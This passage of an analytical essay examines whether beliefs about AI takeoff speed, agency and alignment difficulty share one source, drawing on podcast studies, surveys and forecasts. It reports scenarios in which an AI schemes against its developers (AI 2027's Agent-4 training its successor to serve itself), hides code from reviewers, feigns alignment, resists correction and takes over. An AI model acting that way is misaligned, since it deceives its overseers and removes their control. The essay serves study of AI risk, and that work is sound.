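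The figure of 1.7 roots per pair is only weak evidence against a single source, because a view that neither speaker states might not show up at all, and its consequences would then appear as separate roots. Pairs with one root are also weak evidence for a single source. The models may have found only one disagreement in such a pair, which doesn't show how deep it goes, and the root can differ from pair to pair.

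The large totals also overstate the amount of independent evidence. All 12,761 roots come from different combinations of 193 conclusions, so the same few sentences from one guest can count as a disagreement with dozens of others.

One way to test the idea that pessimists simply trust longer arguments is to count the premises behind their conclusions. On the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. After the researchers adjusted for topic, profession, gender and date, pessimistic conclusions had about half a premise more than neutral ones. The difference is real but small, and within each topic the two sides used a similar mix of facts, forecasts and values, so they seem to argue in much the same way.

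### LeCun against Yampolskiy

According to Field, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Koçak and colleagues use this pair as their main example for existential risk, although the two men appeared in different episodes and weren't answering each other.

LeCun concluded that people overstate the risks and can manage them by developing AI step by step. He argued that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. If someone built an AI to manipulate people, for example, each person would have an equally clever assistant to filter its messages, much as email programs filter spam. Breakthroughs would also spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would hold a decisive lead for long.

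Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of errors for a hundred years or more, while it changed itself and malicious people interfered. A system that can rewrite itself could also store part of its code where nobody had checked it. Because the risk is existential, there would be no second chance after a mistake.

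The models found seven disagreements between them. Three were roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether many good AI systems could make the failures of a bad one recoverable
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to risks that nobody can recover from

The remaining four all derived from the first. In this case, a question about takeoff seems to underlie most of a disagreement about AI risk, which fits the view that discontinuity is the common source.

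The first root in the models contrasts LeCun's premise that superintelligence will emerge gradually with Yampolskiy's premise that AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet malicious people. Both premises could be true. More importantly, Yampolskiy's conclusion doesn't depend on speed. Even if AI took fifty years to become superintelligent, it would still have to run without a fatal error for as long as it existed. Convincing him that takeoff will be gradual would probably change his mind very little, so takeoff speed isn't a crux for him in Bensinger and colleagues' sense.

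The other two roots are hardly separate. In both, the models contrast a statement by LeCun with the same premise from Yampolskiy, that existential risks allow no second chance. If LeCun could show that society would survive the first serious failure, he would win both points. The underlying dispute may be whether any failure of advanced AI would be final, which also determines how much a gradual takeoff would help. If so, the disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy have one root, but it differs from the one to which the models trace the four derivative disagreements.

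Koçak and colleagues say the question underlying the whole exchange is whether people can keep advanced AI controllable as it develops. That is accurate, but it nearly restates LeCun and Yampolskiy's original disagreement, so it doesn't explain why they disagree.

### Emergence versus design

The study also proposes an axis for the existential risk debate as a whole, "emergence versus design". On the design view, AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control. On the emergence view, it is a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what anyone can foresee. This distinction resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that companies grow AI instead of crafting it, but is broader because it covers abilities as well as motives.

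Beliefs about AI takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty could plausibly all come from a view about how well developers can predict what training will produce. If nobody can predict it, abilities may appear without warning, goals may form that no one chose, and methods for controlling the system may fail when people need them. None of this should happen if developers get what they design.

However, the axis combines being able to predict or understand something with being able to control it, and either is possible without the other. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but cannot stop it, while most drivers can stop a car without knowing how the engine works. Similarly, someone might think that AI progress follows predictable trends but that nobody will be able to control the result. The axis connects agency to alignment difficulty quite well, but as with alienness, its connection to a fast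 takeoff is weak, since unpredictable progress could also be slow.

It also fits the pessimists' arguments better than the optimists'. The models grouped the arguments by causal story and identified 70 stories for existential risk. Twelve pessimists made 14 arguments about a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans, and 11 pessimistic arguments were about technology outpacing human oversight. Optimists made 10 arguments that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near term, and six that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it did not evolve. Of these two optimistic stories, only the second is about design. The first is a forecast about timing, which someone could accept while believing that superintelligence will be entirely beyond human control when it comes.

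The axis came from Koçak and colleagues rather than from the models. They matched the optimistic and pessimistic stories to underlying questions by hand, using their own understanding of the debate. Other readers might have sorted the same 70 stories by whether failures are recoverable, or by how soon superintelligence will arrive.

Human checks on the rest of the work found few problems but were limited in scope. Two doctoral students compared 200 of the extracted arguments with the summaries they came from, found nothing invented, and both accepted 196 without reservation. The models had also written those summaries, so this check could not catch anything they had left out or softened when summarizing. It also did not cover the labels of root and derivative, on which the case for a deeper source would depend. To assign those labels, a model has to judge whether two people would still disagree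 about one thing if they had settled another, which even the speakers might find hard to say.

The researchers have released their data, so someone could do a simpler count of how often guests' views on three questions went together: whether progress would be gradual or sudden, whether AI would have goals of its own, and whether it would be hard to control. The records for many guests would have gaps, because Fridman didn't ask everyone the same questions, and a guest who never mentioned takeoff may still have had a firm view of it.

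## People who hold the three beliefs apart

A person can hold or reject each of the three beliefs, so there are eight possible combinations. Some writers accept only some of the beliefs, and a few of them draw unexpected conclusions about the danger from AI. The beliefs seem to go together because the two best-known recent forecasts are at opposite extremes, one affirming all three and the other denying all three.

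### Two worldviews from April 2025

Yudkowsky holds all three beliefs. His institute, MIRI, concludes from them in *The Problem* that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt the development of superintelligence.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others, is a story in which all three beliefs are true. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its research with AI. One of its systems, Agent-4, has goals of its own and trains its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and AI takes over completely in 2030. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Filan and Lifland discuss why Agent-4 can align its successor when humans couldn't align Agent-4. Lifland's main answer is that Agent-4 puts at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers would.

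*AI 2027* has a second ending, in which the developers slow down and the AIs end up aligned, although a few people may hold most of the power. Progress is equally rapid in both endings until the developers decide whether to slow down. So even in a scenario with a fast takeoff and AIs that have their own goals, alignment could succeed or fail, though Lifland says humanity barely gets by in the better ending.

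Two weeks later, Narayanan and Kapoor happened to publish the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They reject a fast takeoff and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They accept that AI methods might improve suddenly, but argue that companies would still have to turn them into products and people would have to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to redesign them around it.

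They also regard AI as a tool, and call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave such a machine an important job. They treat even deliberate deception by an AI system as an engineering problem.

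In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, evidence and predictions that reinforce one another. They warn that mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027* may produce an inconsistent one, and that if they themselves are wrong, they are probably wrong about most of it. But they also write that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other.

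Both claims could be true if the two sets of arguments share a premise. That premise is probably that the main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in laws, in what people allow it to do, and in how slowly it can learn from the real world. An AI system can't remove these limits by improving its own design, so the premise supports gradual takeoff. It also implies that AI is easier to control. It has less to do with agency, since a system with its own goals would face the same limits.

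*AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people "can and should" remain in control of, so its view is partly a recommendation. In a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, one reader concludes that Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, expects AI to become an agent, but slowly. If the reader is right, Narayanan is closer to Yudkowsky on agency than on the other two beliefs.

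In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including the claim that AI progress has strict speed limits. They reply that he mostly talks past them. His position depends on whether AI can improve itself, but theirs doesn't, because they think external limits would still apply if it could.

### What the two groups agree on

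In November 2025, the two groups set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. The article came out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen that nobody has solved alignment, and that on the current path AI systems will keep being misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. So Narayanan and Kapoor don't think alignment is easy, but they think it matters less because people can control AI by other means, which their guide claims doesn't seem particularly hard. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems, but expect such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

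Much of their disagreement over alignment therefore comes from different expectations about how capable AI will become and how soon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if somebody develops and deploys "strong AGI" within the next decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. This is good evidence that, for them at least, the beliefs depend on one another. But the statement defines strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including working autonomously, so anyone who comes to expect it soon has already accepted that AI will have a good deal of agency.

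### Fast takeoff and agency without much alarm

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, agrees with much of what the pessimists believe. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (Barnett, 2023), he writes that AI will eventually be able to defeat all of humanity combined, that it will probably have goals, and that those goals could easily differ a lot from human ones. He finds it plausible that AI will transform the world within several months or a few years. He also says there isn't strong evidence that deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims, is easy to solve.

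Matthew Barnett doesn't think that a difference in values between AIs and humans would necessarily cause a catastrophe. He disagrees with most people in the effective altruism movement about whether AIs would behave well at first and then violently seize power, whether they would unite against humans, and whether people will get only one chance to align them. He wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* in April 2024 that his views made him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation.

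Filan describes Guive Assadi's argument that AIs with different values might leave people alone. If many AIs want different things, they will have to trade, and will need something like property rights. An AI that helped take everything from humans would set a precedent, and a more capable AI might later do the same to it. Lifland objects that intelligence has limits, so there may come a point when no AI needs to fear a better one. He also thinks that, especially in a fast takeoff, a small group might get the chance to decide the whole future at once. Filan agrees that this makes more sense if everything happens quickly. So the speed of takeoff may affect how dangerous misaligned AI is, even if it doesn't affect how hard AI is to align.

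Part of Barnett's disagreement is about values, so facts about takeoff, agency or alignment difficulty wouldn't settle it. He doesn't see why it should matter so much that the human species stays in charge. In the comments on his 2023 post, Greenblatt guesses that a future run by AIs that had taken over would have 10–30% of the value of one under human control. Barnett finds that guess bizarre. Suppose two people both put the chance of such a takeover at 30%. The one who thinks the resulting future would be worth 20% as much as a human-controlled one should expect to lose 24% of the future's value, while the one who thinks it would be worth 90% as much should expect to lose only 3%.

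### Gradual takeoff and serious danger

Christiano thinks a gradual takeoff is more likely than a fast one, but still considers the risk from AI substantial. His definition of "gradual" helps explain why, since it includes a four-year doubling of world output, which might give people only a few years of warning. Four years would be too short for the two engineers in the earlier example, who think alignment will take five years of trial and error.

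In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor who writes as oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a sudden jump in ability nor an AI that seeks power. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them do so. Each step may seem sensible to whoever takes it, since a company that refuses to replace its staff with AI could lose to a competitor that does.

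Someone could therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about takeoff, agency and the technical problem of alignment, and still expect humanity to lose control of its future. Their disagreement would be about whether people keep a useful role. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work, and think businesses will want this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition will push people out of that work too.

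Nielsen thinks AI could be disastrous without going rogue, and suspects that many people dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

### The eight combinations

The table separates people who have taken a fairly clear position on all three questions from people who come close. Some are in the second group because their view of alignment or agency is less clear, and others because their view of takeoff falls near the boundary. *Gradual Disempowerment* isn't in the table because it describes one route to catastrophe, which people with several combinations of beliefs could accept.

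| Takeoff | Agency | Alignment | Clear position on all three | Comes close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Agent | Hard | Yudkowsky, Byrnes | Lifland |
| Fast | Agent | Tractable | | Barnett |
| Fast | Tool | Hard | | |
| Fast | Tool | Tractable | | |
| Gradual | Agent | Hard | | Christiano, Lifland |
| Gradual | Agent | Tractable | | Shah |
| Gradual | Tool | Hard | | |
| Gradual | Tool | Tractable | Narayanan and Kapoor | Hanson |

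Lifland appears twice because his place depends on which stage counts as the start of takeoff. His median estimate is two years from an "automated coder", which can replace a company's human programmers, to superintelligence, and that counts as gradual. If takeoff starts later, with AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, it could take less than a year. He also thinks there is about a 20% chance that going from automated coder to superintelligence will take ten years or more.

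An empty row doesn't mean nobody holds that combination. Two of the empty rows combine a fast takeoff with AI that remains a tool, and plenty of ordinary researchers may think this way, since concentrated power was among the most common worries in Field, Douglas and Krueger's interviews. A company could in principle use AI tools to speed up its research enormously while its managers still chose every goal, and the danger would then come from the managers.

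The combination of gradual takeoff, tool-like AI and hard alignment is harder to make sense of. If AI has no goals of its own, "alignment" mostly means getting it to do a job correctly. That can still be very difficult, just as it is hard to specify a large piece of software, but many people would call it a reliability problem.

### Two kinds of alignment difficulty

One commenter on Heninger's "general factor of doom" answered all nine of his questions. The commenter leans towards short timelines, mostly assumes a fast takeoff, and thinks extinction is more than 90% likely if nobody solves alignment. Still, the commenter doesn't expect it to be hard to teach an AI a set of values. They expect the difficulty to be in corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction from people.

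Those answers are consistent if Belrose and Pope are right that AI can learn human values from text, and Soares is right that better planning gives it more reason to resist correction. Carlsmith leans toward the opposite view, since he would rather developers aim for AI that follows instructions than for AI with exactly the right values.

A survey with only a general question about how hard alignment is would mix the problem of corrigibility with the problem of teaching values. Suppose belief in a fast takeoff correlates at 0.6 with the belief that corrigibility is hard, and has no correlation with the belief that values are hard to teach. If the two beliefs about difficulty are also uncorrelated with each other, and people answer the general question by averaging them, belief in a fast takeoff will correlate at only about 0.42 with the answer.

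The commenter also says that a takeoff lasting a few years is plausible, but that trial and error would still fail. So this person expects a fast takeoff and disaster, but doesn't think disaster depends on the takeoff being fast. The commenter attributes the correlation between most of the answers to an underlying model rather than to mood. People can't always tell what shapes their beliefs, but someone answering from mood alone would have had little reason to treat the two parts of alignment so differently. The commenter also thought good rules for AI would be relatively easy to design but hard to enforce.

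### Changes of mind in 2025 and 2026

If all three beliefs come from one view, a person who changes that view should revise all three. The *AI 2027* group publishes dated forecasts, so readers can follow at least some of its revisions. According to the joint statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. By November, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033.

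The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland brought his forward by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

After the three people moved their AGI forecasts back by two to four years, they still expected progress to speed up dramatically once AI automated AI research, and still thought alignment was extremely important for strong AGI. This is some evidence against a general mood shifting all their answers together, but it is weak evidence about the three beliefs, because views on when AGI will arrive are a poor substitute for views on takeoff.

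In a comment on Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* author writes that the group has changed its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research in April 2025. The size of that speedup matters because the fast takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on AI doing the research. The author doesn't connect the revision to any change in views on agency or alignment.

Narayanan's statements shifted slightly on the other side. In 2025, he and Kapoor explained that they hardly discussed self-improving AI because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence, though they granted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. In the transcript in AI as Normal Technology, he names self-improvement as one way this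 could happen. He said people should take it seriously, but that he wasn't losing sleep over it. He kept the framework but gave the exception more prominence, so this looks more like a change of emphasis than a change of mind.

A participant in the forum discussion reports that Narayanan once said his evaluation would change significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could argue about whether any assistant has met that standard, but commitments like this are useful. If he decided that one had, readers could check whether he revised his views on agency and control as well as on timing.

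A change in someone's overall risk estimate is less informative, because it doesn't show on its own whether they changed their mind about takeoff, agency, alignment or something else. Carlsmith first estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe before 2070, then raised his estimate in May 2022. Barnett wasn't sure whether Carlsmith had met new arguments or had come to find the old ones more convincing.

### How much the exceptions prove

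A single coherent exception refutes the claim that one of the beliefs requires another. Christiano's position shows that someone can coherently expect serious danger without expecting a fast takeoff, and Barnett's shows that someone can coherently expect powerful AI with its own goals without expecting disaster. Neither refutes the weaker claim that the beliefs tend to go together.

Even if the three beliefs strongly tended to go together, many people would hold some without the others. The example of a common source used invented correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. With those correlations, if answers follow a bell curve and half of all people hold each belief, about 58% of people would hold all three beliefs or none, compared with 25% if the beliefs were unrelated. The other 42% would hold only one or two of the beliefs, despite the common source.

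Well-known writers are also a poor sample. People who give similar answers to every question hold positions that are easy to summarise and make for a good debate, so they may attract more attention than people with mixed views. A sample of well-known writers would then make the beliefs look more closely connected than they are. Choosing people because they are exceptions makes the beliefs look less connected. To find out how common each of the eight combinations is, a researcher would have to choose people without knowing their views, then ask about corrigibility and the teaching of values separately.

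## Whether a common source would leave one question to settle

If most people's beliefs about takeoff, agency and alignment difficulty came from one view of advanced intelligence, the single-crux hypothesis could still be right. People could debate that view, and deciding whether it is correct might settle which AI risks matter most.

### How one answer could settle the ranking

A common source would settle something only if it caused the three beliefs or gave people a good reason to hold them. Helping a pollster guess people's answers would not be enough.

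In an invented example, Ana and Ben disagree about whether advanced AI will come from a sudden break with earlier methods. Ana puts the chance at 50% and Ben at 10%. They agree about everything else, including that misaligned AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if there is a break and a 2% chance if there isn't, and that misuse has an 8% chance either way. Overall, Ana puts the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment at 16% and Ben puts it at 4.8%, so Ana ranks misalignment above misuse and Ben ranks it below. If they found out that a break was coming, both would rank misalignment first, and if they found out that it wasn't, both would rank misuse first. Either answer would settle their disagreement without a separate discussion of takeoff, agency or alignment.

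The effect on the ranking could be even stronger if misuse also depends on alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that catastrophic misuse of AGI seems to require AGI that is at least fairly well aligned. Someone who wants to set up a dictatorship, for example, can't use an AGI that won't carry out the plan. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, by contrast, treats the danger from misuse as unaffected by how hard alignment is.

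Let m be the chance that AGI is misaligned, t the chance that a misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe, and u the chance that people misuse an aligned one catastrophically. Then

risk from misalignment = m × t

risk from misuse = (1 − m) × u

If t is 50% and u is 20%, someone who thinks m is 10% should put the risk from misalignment at 5% and the risk from misuse at 18%. Someone who thinks m is 50% should put misalignment at 25% and misuse at 10%. A source that convinced people alignment is harder would therefore raise their estimate of misalignment risk and lower their estimate of misuse risk, which could change which one ranks higher.

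Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that whether the two risks trade off like this depends on the context, and that in principle some approaches to alignment wouldn't make misuse any easier. They also assume that AGI pursues goals. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool has less reason to think misuse depends on alignment, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, lists several catastrophes that tools could cause. For example, tools might make a totalitarian government permanently stable, or automate research so that a terrorist group could develop a superweapon in secret.

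### What it costs to make the question deeper

Ana and Ben have a definite question to settle. A factor in a survey is only a pattern in many people's answers, and nobody can change their mind about a pattern. Before it can serve as a crux, somebody has to state it as a claim that evidence could count for or against. Here are three attempts, from the most concrete to the most abstract:

- Large language models will not reach superintelligence.
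- The first superintelligent systems will get their skills mainly from reward, not from human text, and those skills will carry over to almost every field.
- Advanced intelligence will be very different.

A superintelligent language model would refute the claim that language models won't reach superintelligence, and weaker evidence could count against it sooner. For example, Byrnes thinks they will never build a billion-dollar company without human help. People might still disagree over whether a heavily modified system was a language model. The larger problem is that little follows from the claim. If language models fall short, superintelligence might arrive suddenly by another route, or not for a century.

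More follows from the claim about reward, because Byrnes's arguments about agency and alignment both depend on it, but it is also harder to test. Evidence against it could come from a system that made original discoveries in many fields and did nearly as well without its reward training, or from one whose reward training in mathematics did not improve its judgement in law or business. People would disagree about how much of either kind of evidence would be enough to reject the claim.

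A contributor to *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* is 90% confident that successful training will continue to depend on frequent, detailed feedback, as when a model predicts text, and that learning from scratch from rare rewards will mostly fail. Partly for this reason, they are a little under 90% confident that the strongest models will remain easy to correct. If either claim turned out to be false, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise a lot. Their belief about training is a common source on a small scale, because it supports their belief about alignment. But they also give 75% to the claim that nobody has a good plan for a world full of powerful systems that are dangerous only when people aim them at something harmful. If that problem turned out to be easy, their estimate would fall a lot. Settling the question about training would not settle this question about misuse.

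It is hard to think of any observation that would count against the claim that advanced intelligence will be very different. A friendly chatbot isn't advanced enough to test the claim, and an unfriendly one seems to confirm it. The claim appears to support all three beliefs only because "different" changes its meaning, which makes it three separate claims. AI that differs from past trends might improve suddenly, AI that differs from a tool might have goals, and AI that differs from people might be hard to align.

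The table uses invented numbers to show the drawback of abstraction. In the example, someone is 80% confident in each claim, and then a language model runs a large company on its own for a year. How much this changes their view of alignment depends on how strongly the event counts against the claim and how much the claim matters for alignment.

| Claim | How much likelier the event is if the claim is false | Confidence in the claim afterwards | How much the claim, if true, adds to the chance that alignment is hard | Fall in that chance after the event |
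|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models will fall short | 10 times | 29% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Skills will come from reward and carry over | Twice | 67% | 40 points | 5 points |
| Advanced intelligence will be very different | No likelier | 80% | 60 points | None |

The event makes the person nearly abandon the concrete claim, which had little to do with alignment, but doesn't affect the abstract claim, which matters most for alignment. A deeper question is worth more only if people can still find evidence about it. *List of disagreements in AI safety* criticizes debates about AI for using very few concrete examples, chiefly AlphaGo and the difference between humans and chimpanzees. It also says it is unclear how anyone could change another person's intuitions from the outside.

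### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs reasoning workshops that teach a method for dealing with this problem, called double crux. Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for another claim, B, that they also disagree about. The person who believes A must be willing to give it up if B is false, and the person who rejects A must be willing to accept it if B is true. In CFAR's example, A is that schoolchildren should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Finding B is progress even if nobody knows whether it is true, because the two people now agree about what would settle their disagreement.

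Ideally, B is more concrete than A. If B is still too vague to check, the pair start again from B and look for a C, then a D, until they reach something they can look up or test.

Someone looking for a common source usually moves from a specific belief, such as that takeoff will last a few weeks, to a general view about intelligence. The general view explains more but is harder to check, so a pair using double crux would have to move back to more specific claims. For instance, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI developers will need to share much of what their systems have learned. According to *List of disagreements in AI safety*, Hanson would agree with Yudkowsky if building AGI took very few insights. If Yudkowsky would also change his mind on learning that it took thousands, the number of insights is a double crux for them. That number is still hard to determine, but researchers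 can at least look at how many insights went into existing systems.

Critics of the method think double cruxes are rare. An informed person's view on a hard subject usually rests on many considerations, so losing one changes little, and the consideration that matters most to one person may not matter to the other. CFAR allows for this, and says that people who each have something like eight partial cruxes should say so and carry on as best they can. Defenders reply that many considerations can depend on one unstated assumption. A person might have a dozen reasons to think a dropped ball will accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, all of which would be irrelevant if the person turned out to be standing on the moon.

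A common source would be an assumption of that kind. The limited evidence suggests that such assumptions are hard to find in arguments about AI. The podcast study found an average of 1.7 root disagreements per pair, and each of the best cruxes in the adversarial collaboration would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. There is also little evidence about how well double crux works in general. In the CFAR handbook chapter *Double Crux*, Sabien labels the material "preliminary/tentative".

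### Why the ranking needs more than an estimate of misalignment

Ana and Ben's disagreement was easy to settle because they had the same estimate of misuse. Two other people might both put the chance of a catastrophe through misalignment at 10%, while one puts the chance of a catastrophe through misuse at 2% and the other at 20%. They would rank the two risks in opposite orders even if they agreed completely about takeoff, agency and alignment.

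A discovery about the common source might still bring them together. If it raised their shared estimate of misalignment to 30%, both would rank misalignment first, and if it lowered the estimate to 1%, both would rank misuse first. But if the new estimate fell anywhere between 2% and 20%, they would go on disagreeing. The rescue therefore works best if the answer turns out to be extreme. (This assumes that their estimates of misuse stay the same.)

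Many well-known estimates of AI risk cover misalignment but not misuse. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), covers only catastrophes that centre on misaligned AI seeking power, and a footnote excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Someone who accepts the 5% could therefore think, without contradiction, that misuse is a far smaller danger or a far greater one.

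A belief can also affect several risks at once without changing their order. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median forecast for 2031 cybercrime losses reported to the FBI was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. If progress was rapid, the median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

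So one belief about the pace of progress affects forecasts of very different harms. But if rapid progress made misalignment and misuse each five times as likely, people would worry more about both without changing which they ranked higher. The survey can't show whether this would happen, because it doesn't divide the large catastrophes into misalignment and misuse. It does show that the median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress was slow, and about 67% if it was rapid. The pace of progress may therefore be a better crux for whether to worry about AI or about something else than for which AI risk to worry about.

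### How much of the ranking a source could explain

A common source explains less of the variation in people's rankings when the steps linking it to those rankings are weak. Suppose a survey records each person's ranking as a number, such as their estimate of misalignment risk divided by their estimate of misuse risk. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the source has a correlation of 0.8 with beliefs about alignment difficulty, and that those beliefs have a correlation of 0.6 with the ranking. If the source affects the ranking only through those beliefs, its correlation with the ranking is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Squaring this gives about 0.23, so the source explains about 23% of the variation in rankings.

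Both steps in this example are fairly strong, but if everyone came to agree about the source and nothing else changed, the standard deviation of the rankings would still be about 88% of what it was.

Alignment difficulty explains 36% of the variation in the ranking, which is more than the common source does. A source that affects the ranking only through alignment difficulty can never explain more than alignment difficulty does. To explain more, the source would also have to affect the ranking in other ways, perhaps through takeoff and agency. If these raised its correlation with the ranking from 0.48 to 0.7, it would explain about half of the variation.

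Other effects could reduce the correlation. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will improve suddenly may worry more about misaligned AI, but also about whichever government gets the technology first. If that reduced the correlation by 0.2, to 0.28, the source would explain only about 8% of the variation.

### How researchers have ranked the risks

The most direct evidence about rankings comes from a survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in August 2020 and published in 2021. They sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The outcomes ranged from human extinction to people permanently losing some of their influence over the future. The scenarios were:

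- a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- several AIs turn out to have learned to seek influence, and people lose control once the AIs are capable enough
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about
- developments in AI lead to a disastrous war or make one much worse
- people deliberately misuse AI in some other way

The researchers all had to assume that a catastrophe had happened, so their answers reflected only which route they thought most likely, not how worried they were overall. The median estimates were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Individual researchers spread their estimates much less evenly. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher, and 89% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Their median confidence in their answers was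 low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The survey had no separate questions about takeoff, agency or alignment difficulty, so it can't show whether those beliefs explain the rankings. But the first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and only the first requires a fast takeoff. A researcher who stopped expecting a fast takeoff could move probability from the first scenario to the second or third and still think misalignment more likely than misuse. Some may have done so, since 69% said they now thought the first scenario less likely than when they entered the field.

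These answers are now six years old and predate today's chatbots. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the closest recent equivalent, but it uses a much weaker definition of catastrophe, which requires only more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. Assuming no new measures against the risks, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for centralisation of power and about 17% for misalignment.

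Those figures are too close to rank the risks reliably. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so each average is based on between 34 and 163 people, and the people who rated misalignment weren't always the ones who rated weapons. The order may therefore not match any individual's ranking. The experts disagreed especially widely about the chance of catastrophe from misalignment and from centralisation of power, two of the risks whose order is in dispute.

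With "pragmatic" measures in place, the estimates fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for centralisation of power and 9% for misalignment. The estimate for competition between AI developers fell further, from about 17% to 7%. So the ranking also depends on which problems people expect governments and companies to deal with, and those expectations depend little on a view about the nature of intelligence.

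Researchers could test more directly whether a proposed common source would leave one question to settle by using the Forecasting Research Institute's method. They would ask the same people to estimate the risks of misalignment and misuse twice, once supposing that the source is true and once supposing that it is false. If most people's rankings of the two risks reversed in the same direction, the source would be a strong candidate for a single crux. If both estimates rose and fell together, or if people who agreed about the source still ranked the risks differently, there would be more than one question to settle.
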